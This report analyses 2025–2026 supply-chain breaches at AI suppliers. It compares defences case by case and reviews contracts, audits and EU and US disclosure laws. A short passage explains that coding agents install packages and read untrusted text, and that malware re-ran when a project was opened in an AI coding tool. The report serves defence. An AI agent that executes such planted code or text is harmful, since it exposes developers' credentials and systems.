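The blogger insanitybit proposes separating network access from access to secrets, and thinks this would work better than waiting periods against several of Woodruff's ten attacks. In a build pipeline, the machine that downloads packages would hold no secrets for malware to steal. The machine that signs the finished app would have no internet access, so malware there couldn't send anything out. OpenAI's Mac pipeline combined downloading and signing.

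Coding agents need similar treatment because they install packages and read strangers' text. A developer can run the agent in a container, a closed-off environment with a copy of the project but none of the developer's passwords or personal files. The container should also be disposable, so that the developer can delete the whole environment instead of searching for each hidden piece of malware. According to Borecraft, the TanStack malware could run again when somebody opened the project in Claude Code or VS Code, long after they had removed the package.

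### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that no real program uses, so any attempt to use it means that someone has accessed something they shouldn't have. A company might leave a different decoy Amazon key in a settings file on each build machine. If malware copies the file and a thief tries the key, the company gets an alert identifying the machine the key came from.

A decoy login would have been useful in the October LiteLLM attack because, as Martin reports, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins within hours. A victim whose stolen logins included a decoy could have learned of the theft that afternoon and replaced the real keys. A decoy can't stop the first theft, and it doesn't help if the thief only wants files, like the one who read Uber's driver's licenses. Some thieves can also recognize common decoys without using them.

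### Cutting off a supplier

When a supplier reports a breach, its customers need to know which credentials it holds, who can revoke them and what will stop working when they are revoked. A payroll company that has practised disconnecting its AI provider can do it on a Sunday morning and send staff a prepared notice that the chatbot is unavailable. Without that practice, it may spend the morning looking for the only employee with the right login. LiteLLM's infected Docker images stayed up for almost an hour after PyPI had blocked the package, partly because the company had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry.

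Grafana Labs was faster in one respect, suspending every application connected to its GitHub account within about three and a half hours of confirming its breach on a Saturday evening. But it took nearly 30 hours to confirm that it had dealt with every credential the attackers might have reached, and they had begun copying its code two days before Grafana knew of the breach. Uber's two-day delay in disconnecting Fireworks also began before Uber had heard about the problem. Practice at cutting off suppliers can save hours, but only after a company learns of the problem.

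### The six cases compared

The table assumes that the company best placed to use a defence had it working at the time of the attack, and that the attacker didn't change plans. For the four package cases, it covers both the projects that published the malware and the companies that installed it. It omits spending caps and model signing because the main known harm in these cases was stolen data and credentials.

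| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Axios | TanStack | Mixpanel | Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a fingerprint | would have stopped | would have stopped | would have stopped | would have stopped | no effect | no effect |
| One-day waiting period | would have stopped | would have stopped | would have stopped | would have stopped | no effect | no effect |
| Component list | would have limited | would have limited | would have limited | would have limited | no effect | no effect |
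| Short-lived publishing credentials | would have limited | no effect | would have limited | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Requiring an attestation | would have stopped | no effect | would have stopped | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Second person's approval | would have stopped | would have limited | would have stopped | would have stopped | no effect | no effect |
| Isolated build steps | would have stopped | no effect | would have limited | would have limited | no effect | no effect |
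| Narrow permissions | no effect | would have stopped | no effect | would have limited | would have limited | would have limited |
| Limits by network address | would have limited | would have limited | no effect | would have limited | would have limited | would have limited |
| 90-day expiry | no effect | would have stopped | no effect | no effect | no effect | would have limited |
| Complete rotation | would have stopped | would have stopped | no effect | would have limited | no effect | would have limited |
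| Secrets kept out of logs | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | would have limited |
| Restricted outgoing connections | would have limited | would have limited | would have limited | would have limited | no effect | no effect |
| Decoy credentials | would have limited | would have limited | would have limited | would have limited | no effect | would have limited |
| Rehearsed cut-off | would have limited | would have limited | no effect | would have limited | no effect | would have limited |

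Several of these entries are debatable. For example, short-lived publishing credentials might have stopped the March LiteLLM attack altogether, because the attackers stole a permanent token and used it later. But their malware was already running in LiteLLM's pipeline and could have used a temporary token there before it expired, as TanStack's attackers did.

The chief executive of the security company Socket thinks trusted publishing would have made no difference in the Axios attack, since the attackers controlled the maintainer's computer. The table rates it slightly more favourably because the attackers would at least have had to use the official pipeline, where other contributors might have noticed. Requiring attestations would have blocked the packages in both the Axios attack and the March LiteLLM attack, because the attackers uploaded them directly, but attackers who used the official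 pipeline would have received a valid attestation.

The entries for a second person's approval assume that the registry itself enforces it. A rule that exists only on GitHub would not have stopped the March attackers, who uploaded LiteLLM straight to PyPI. In October the attacker had tokens from two engineers and the owner's power to change the rules, so requiring approval might only have delayed the attack.

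Complete credential rotation is counted as a defence that would have stopped the March attack because the Trivy attackers relied on access that survived the first clean-up. LiteLLM could also have replaced its own publishing credentials in the five days between the attack on Trivy's users and the poisoned release. It's unclear whether this would have been enough, because nobody has published exactly when the malware stole the credentials.

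Narrow permissions might be rated too highly in the Fireworks column. Cursor's key could already only read one storage area, and the attack continued because of what was stored there. For Uber, a narrower key might have exposed fewer licenses, but Fireworks presumably needed to read some of them to do its work.

Mixpanel's column is nearly empty because the attackers deceived an employee to reach data that the company was supposed to have. If they used a fake login page, a passkey would probably have been the best protection. OpenAI couldn't set up passkeys for Mixpanel's employees, but it could have sent account numbers to Mixpanel without the names and email addresses.

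## What do contracts, audits and laws require of suppliers?

Before signing a contract, many companies send the supplier a security questionnaire, which can have hundreds of questions. A furniture shop that wants a chatbot might ask whether the supplier encrypts stored chats, requires two-factor login and closes the accounts of staff who leave. The supplier answers the questions itself, and the shop usually can't check the answers.

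It's hard to test whether good questionnaire answers predict fewer breaches, because suppliers keep their answers private and many breaches never become public. The 2026 cases give some reason to doubt it. If a customer had asked LiteLLM that summer whether it revokes leaked keys, the company could have answered yes in good faith, because its staff had listed the exposed keys they needed to revoke. WorkOS could truthfully have described the strong protections on most of its internal tools. Questionnaires are probably more useful for ruling out suppliers that lack basic protections than for ranking the rest.

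### What a SOC 2 report attests

A SOC 2 report is stronger evidence than a supplier's own assurances because an outside accounting firm writes it, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The supplier describes its systems and the controls that protect them, and the firm gives an opinion on that description. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

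Auditors test many controls by checking only a sample of cases. Suppose 200 people left a supplier during the year, and the IT staff forgot to close five of their accounts. An auditor who checks 25 of the 200 at random has about a 51% chance of missing all five. The auditor would then report no problem with that control, even though an attacker would need only one of the forgotten accounts.

The supplier also decides which systems the report covers. The supplier may leave out its cloud host's controls and list only what it assumes the host does. Fireworks's second intrusion came through its host, so a customer worried about that route would have needed the host's report too. A SOC 2 report can also list tasks for the customer, such as removing passwords from the data it sends to the supplier.

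ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing security. A certification body checks that a company identifies its risks, chooses protections and reviews them regularly. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. A buyer can learn from it that somebody is responsible for security and follows a process, but not whether a particular storage area contains old passwords.

David thinks buyers should ask what an AI supplier holds and what else someone could reach with it, and that they can't learn this from a SOC 2 badge or a promise of zero data retention. Fireworks promised zero data retention for its inference service and, according to 杨, for its training toolkit and a component called Nexus. The attackers took data that Fireworks stored elsewhere, so Fireworks may have kept its promise. A buyer therefore needs to ask about each product separately, and about support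 tickets and invoices.

### Deadlines and liability in contracts

Contracts often require a supplier to report a breach within a fixed time, such as 72 hours. When that period starts matters as much as its length. If it starts when the supplier first suspects an intrusion, the customer can replace its keys while the investigation continues. But if it starts only when the supplier confirms that this customer's data was involved, the supplier can say nothing for weeks without violating the contract.

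Suppliers commonly limit their liability, often to what the customer paid over the previous year. A clinic that pays $30,000 a year for an AI note-taking service might spend $400,000 on lawyers, letters to patients and credit monitoring after a breach, and recover only $30,000 from the supplier. A customer can negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, but a young supplier may not have the money to pay that much.

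These requirements don't help with free packages. Open-source licenses usually disclaim all liability, and the companies that installed Axios had no contract with the volunteer whose account the attackers stole.

### How soon customers heard

Mixpanel writes in *Our response to a recent security incident* that it detected the text-message phishing on November 8, 2025. OpenAI writes that Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on November 9. Both dates could be right if Mixpanel noticed the messages first and the intruder a day later. Neither company gives the date on which Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it did so shortly after the discovery. OpenAI therefore heard of the breach before November 25, but had to wait until then to receive the stolen data and find out whom the breach affected.

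Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on October 6, 2026, and told Uber on October 9. Notion didn't hear until the evening of November 2, which was 27 days after that discovery but nine days after the October 24 intrusion. It's unclear whether the earlier misuse or the October 24 intrusion exposed Notion's chats.

| Supplier and customer | Supplier noticed | Customer heard | Affected people heard |
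|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel and OpenAI | November 8, 2025 | First notice undated, data on November 25 | From November 26 |
| Fireworks and Uber | October 6, 2026 | October 9 | Notice dated November 10 |
| Fireworks and Notion | October 6 or 24, 2026 | November 2 | November 9 |

Mixpanel's notice does not explain why the company took 17 days to hand over the dataset, and it describes the response as prompt. Notion does not explain its wait either. Fireworks was still investigating, and its findings changed during that time. Fireworks did not confirm the final set of Notion's data until November 8.

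The volume of data may also have slowed Fireworks AI down. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the October 24 breach who said it involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. But a supplier doesn't need to read every file before warning a customer to replace a key.

Customers also added delays. Notion contacted the affected workspaces one day after it received the final dataset. According to Reuters, Uber's investigation confirmed on October 13 that the intruder had used the credentials to read its data. Uber's notice to drivers is dated four weeks later. Part of the difference is probably because Uber had to match license records to people and send notices in many states, including to about 1,873 people in Rhode Island.

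Some affected customers never get a warning. Elastic, a search software company that used the Drift chatbot, received no notice that the 2025 thefts had affected it, but it investigated anyway and found that its connection to Drift's email feature had exposed one account.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems in products sold in the EU. The Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from routers to downloaded apps. According to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers must report both vulnerabilities that attackers are reliably known to have exploited and severe incidents, such as those that put malicious code into a product or its users' systems.

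*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the reporting deadlines for manufacturers. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident or actively exploited vulnerability, and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour report for an incident.

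A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Manufacturers have less reason to delay because the early warning can be brief and, under the Act, reporting doesn't by itself increase their liability.

The manufacturer's report goes to a national response team and to ENISA. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, incorrectly describes it as public. Manufacturers submit the report through a platform that Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes as live. The manufacturer must separately inform affected users, and the authorities can do so if it doesn't. The authorities can also tell the public when that would help contain an incident.

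The altered Claude Code extension that reached Cursor's users on October 29 looks like a reportable incident, because it put malicious code on their machines. The October attack on LiteLLM probably qualifies too. LiteLLM is open source, but its developer sells an enterprise version, and the Act covers open-source software that its maker uses to earn money.

The Act leaves out many of the suppliers in the other cases. It excludes free software that its developers don't monetize, so a volunteer project such as Axios would normally have no duty to report. Registries such as PyPI and npm don't count as sellers of packages merely because they host them. The Act gives lighter duties, including some reporting, to organizations that provide lasting support to open-source projects, which it calls stewards.

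The Act also excludes most online services, unless they are part of how a product works and the product's manufacturer is responsible for them. It would therefore not cover the thefts from Mixpanel's analytics system or Uber's storage.

Brombach explains that the duty covers incidents inside a company's own development systems only if they could compromise products in use. OpenAI lost credentials in the TanStack attack before the duty began. A similar theft today would be a difficult case because the affected repositories held signing certificates but OpenAI found no sign of misuse.

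If attackers exploit a flaw in someone else's component, the manufacturer of the finished product must report it. Addleshaw Goddard therefore advises manufacturers to make suppliers promise to tell them early about such flaws. The wider duties to design secure products and handle vulnerabilities begin in December 2027.

### Cloud services, banks and personal data

NIS2, an EU directive, covers online services that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. It applies to medium-sized and large organizations in listed sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing. They must manage the risks from their suppliers and report significant incidents. An inference provider such as Fireworks is probably covered as a cloud service if it is large enough and offers its service in the EU. A small analytics firm may not be covered, and a theft may not be serious enough to report. National laws also differ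 on when the reporting period begins.

DORA applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies. A bank must notify its regulator of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. DORA also regulates the bank's contracts with technology suppliers, which must, for example, require the supplier to help when an incident affects the service. The EU supervises some of the largest suppliers directly, but DORA affects most AI startups only through the contracts their financial customers ask them to sign.

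The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in any industry. The company that decides how to use the data has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A supplier that handles the data for that company must notify it "without undue delay", but the regulation doesn't set a deadline in hours. These rules don't cover stolen source code, API keys or training methods unless they include personal data.

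These deadlines all run from when the company that must report an incident becomes aware of it. If a supplier takes 27 days to tell a bank about a breach, the bank can still meet its own deadline even though its customers will have waited nearly a month. A contract with a short notice period can shorten this delay, but only if the supplier notices the breach quickly.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack and to report serious incidents. The Act sets separate security requirements for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment.

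A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the duties for general-purpose models. Its security section focuses on model weights. Developers that sign the code specify which attackers their protections are meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a government. They also agree to report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as the theft of its weights.

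The known supplier breaches mostly fall outside these duties. Mixpanel lost contact details, and Mercor lost data about experts and possibly about clients' projects. Neither is known to have lost a leading model's weights. Fireworks lost unfinished weights belonging to its customers, but the Act's rules for the most capable models would apply only if one of those customers' models was capable enough.

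In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Move78 International founder Sharma agrees that a supply-chain attack isn't automatically a serious incident under the Act. Sharma is more concerned with deployers, the organizations that use an AI system in their work. OpenAI can describe what happened on its own machines, but not at a recruitment agency that uses its models to rank applicants. The agency should record which apps and keys it was using at the time and whether it found anything unusual. Otherwise it may have little evidence to give a regulator beyond OpenAI's press statement.

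### American disclosure laws

A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a breach at a supplier can count. But a theft that seriously affects 149,346 drivers may not be material for a company as large as Uber. Privately owned suppliers generally have no such duty to disclose.

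Every US state requires companies to notify residents when certain personal data leaks, typically a name combined with something sensitive, such as a driver's license or bank account number. The company that owns the data must notify the residents, while a supplier that merely holds it must tell the owner. These laws cover the driver's licenses stolen from Uber, but they generally don't cover the names and email addresses exposed at Mixpanel, and they never cover company secrets.

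California tightened its breach-notification law, which since January 2026 has given companies 30 days from discovering a breach to tell residents. Uber's notice is dated 32 days after Fireworks's warning and 28 days after Uber confirmed the access, so whether it fell within 30 days depends on which day counts as the discovery. The law also allows extra time to work out the scope of a breach, so the dates alone don't show that Uber was late.

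On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. The filing must describe the main risks to the business, which for an AI company would include dependence on a few cloud hosts and the possible theft of its models through a supplier. Buyers of the shares can sue if the filing leaves out something material. Once the registration takes effect, Anthropic must also disclose material incidents as they happen.

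### What the laboratories promise

The laboratories have also made security commitments, mainly about model weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025, was meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and many insiders from stealing the weights. It did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically with new methods, a small number of other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders", a category that could include employees with access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic has since revised its policy.

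Despite these exclusions, Anthropic's standard covered state-backed attacks that were not aimed at the company in particular. Google attributes the Axios attack, for example, to a North Korean group, but the attack hit anyone who installed the package. The standard would not have covered a foreign agency that spent a year recruiting one of Anthropic's engineers. RAND's two highest security levels are meant for attackers of that kind.

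The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the kinds of security controls that OpenAI expects for its more dangerous models, including checks on the software supply chain. It doesn't specify which attackers fall outside its protection, which makes it harder for an outsider to judge whether a given attack would count as a failure.

A standard for protecting weights also covers little of what else can be stolen or misused. The outsiders who reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access could send the model questions without needing a copy of the weights. Protecting training methods, customers' chats and API keys from theft depends on a laboratory's ordinary security program and its contracts.

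### Can the market do this without rules?

Supporters of market pressure can point to customers that left their suppliers. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel within weeks and raised its requirements for other suppliers. Meta reportedly ended its work with Mercor, and Notion and Uber disconnected Fireworks. A large customer can also ask for protections suited to its own data much faster than a legislature can write them. JPMorganChase tried to do this across a whole industry with an open letter to its suppliers.

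But a breach doesn't always do much harm to a supplier's business. Claims Journal reported on November 10, five weeks after the first Fireworks intrusion, that Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July. The talks may have begun before the extent of the breaches was known, and investors may yet change their minds. Mercor claims that the leading laboratories have given it more work since its breach.

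Buyers also can't easily tell how secure a supplier is, so a supplier that spends heavily on security may lose business to a cheaper one that fills in the questionnaire just as well. The people who suffer most may not be customers. Uber's drivers, for example, didn't choose Fireworks and had probably never heard of it, so they couldn't have taken their business elsewhere.

Opponents of mandatory rules reply that companies end up focusing on satisfying auditors rather than stopping attackers. A startup with two security engineers may have one of them filling in forms during an intrusion. The European rules make this worse because a single incident can require several reports to different authorities, with different deadlines. A proposed EU reform would let companies submit these reports through a single entry point, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that the thresholds and deadlines would still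 differ. Regulators also can't fine the volunteers who maintain much of the software.

The case for requiring disclosure is stronger than the case for prescribing particular protections. The public can follow Uber's breach almost day by day, largely because state laws made the company file notices. Nobody outside Mixpanel and OpenAI knows when Mixpanel first contacted OpenAI, because neither company had to publish it. Earlier and fuller notices would also help the market by letting customers punish companies for breaches they would otherwise never hear about.

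It's too early to tell whether the newest rules improve security. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty took effect less than three months ago, and ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is due by September 2028.
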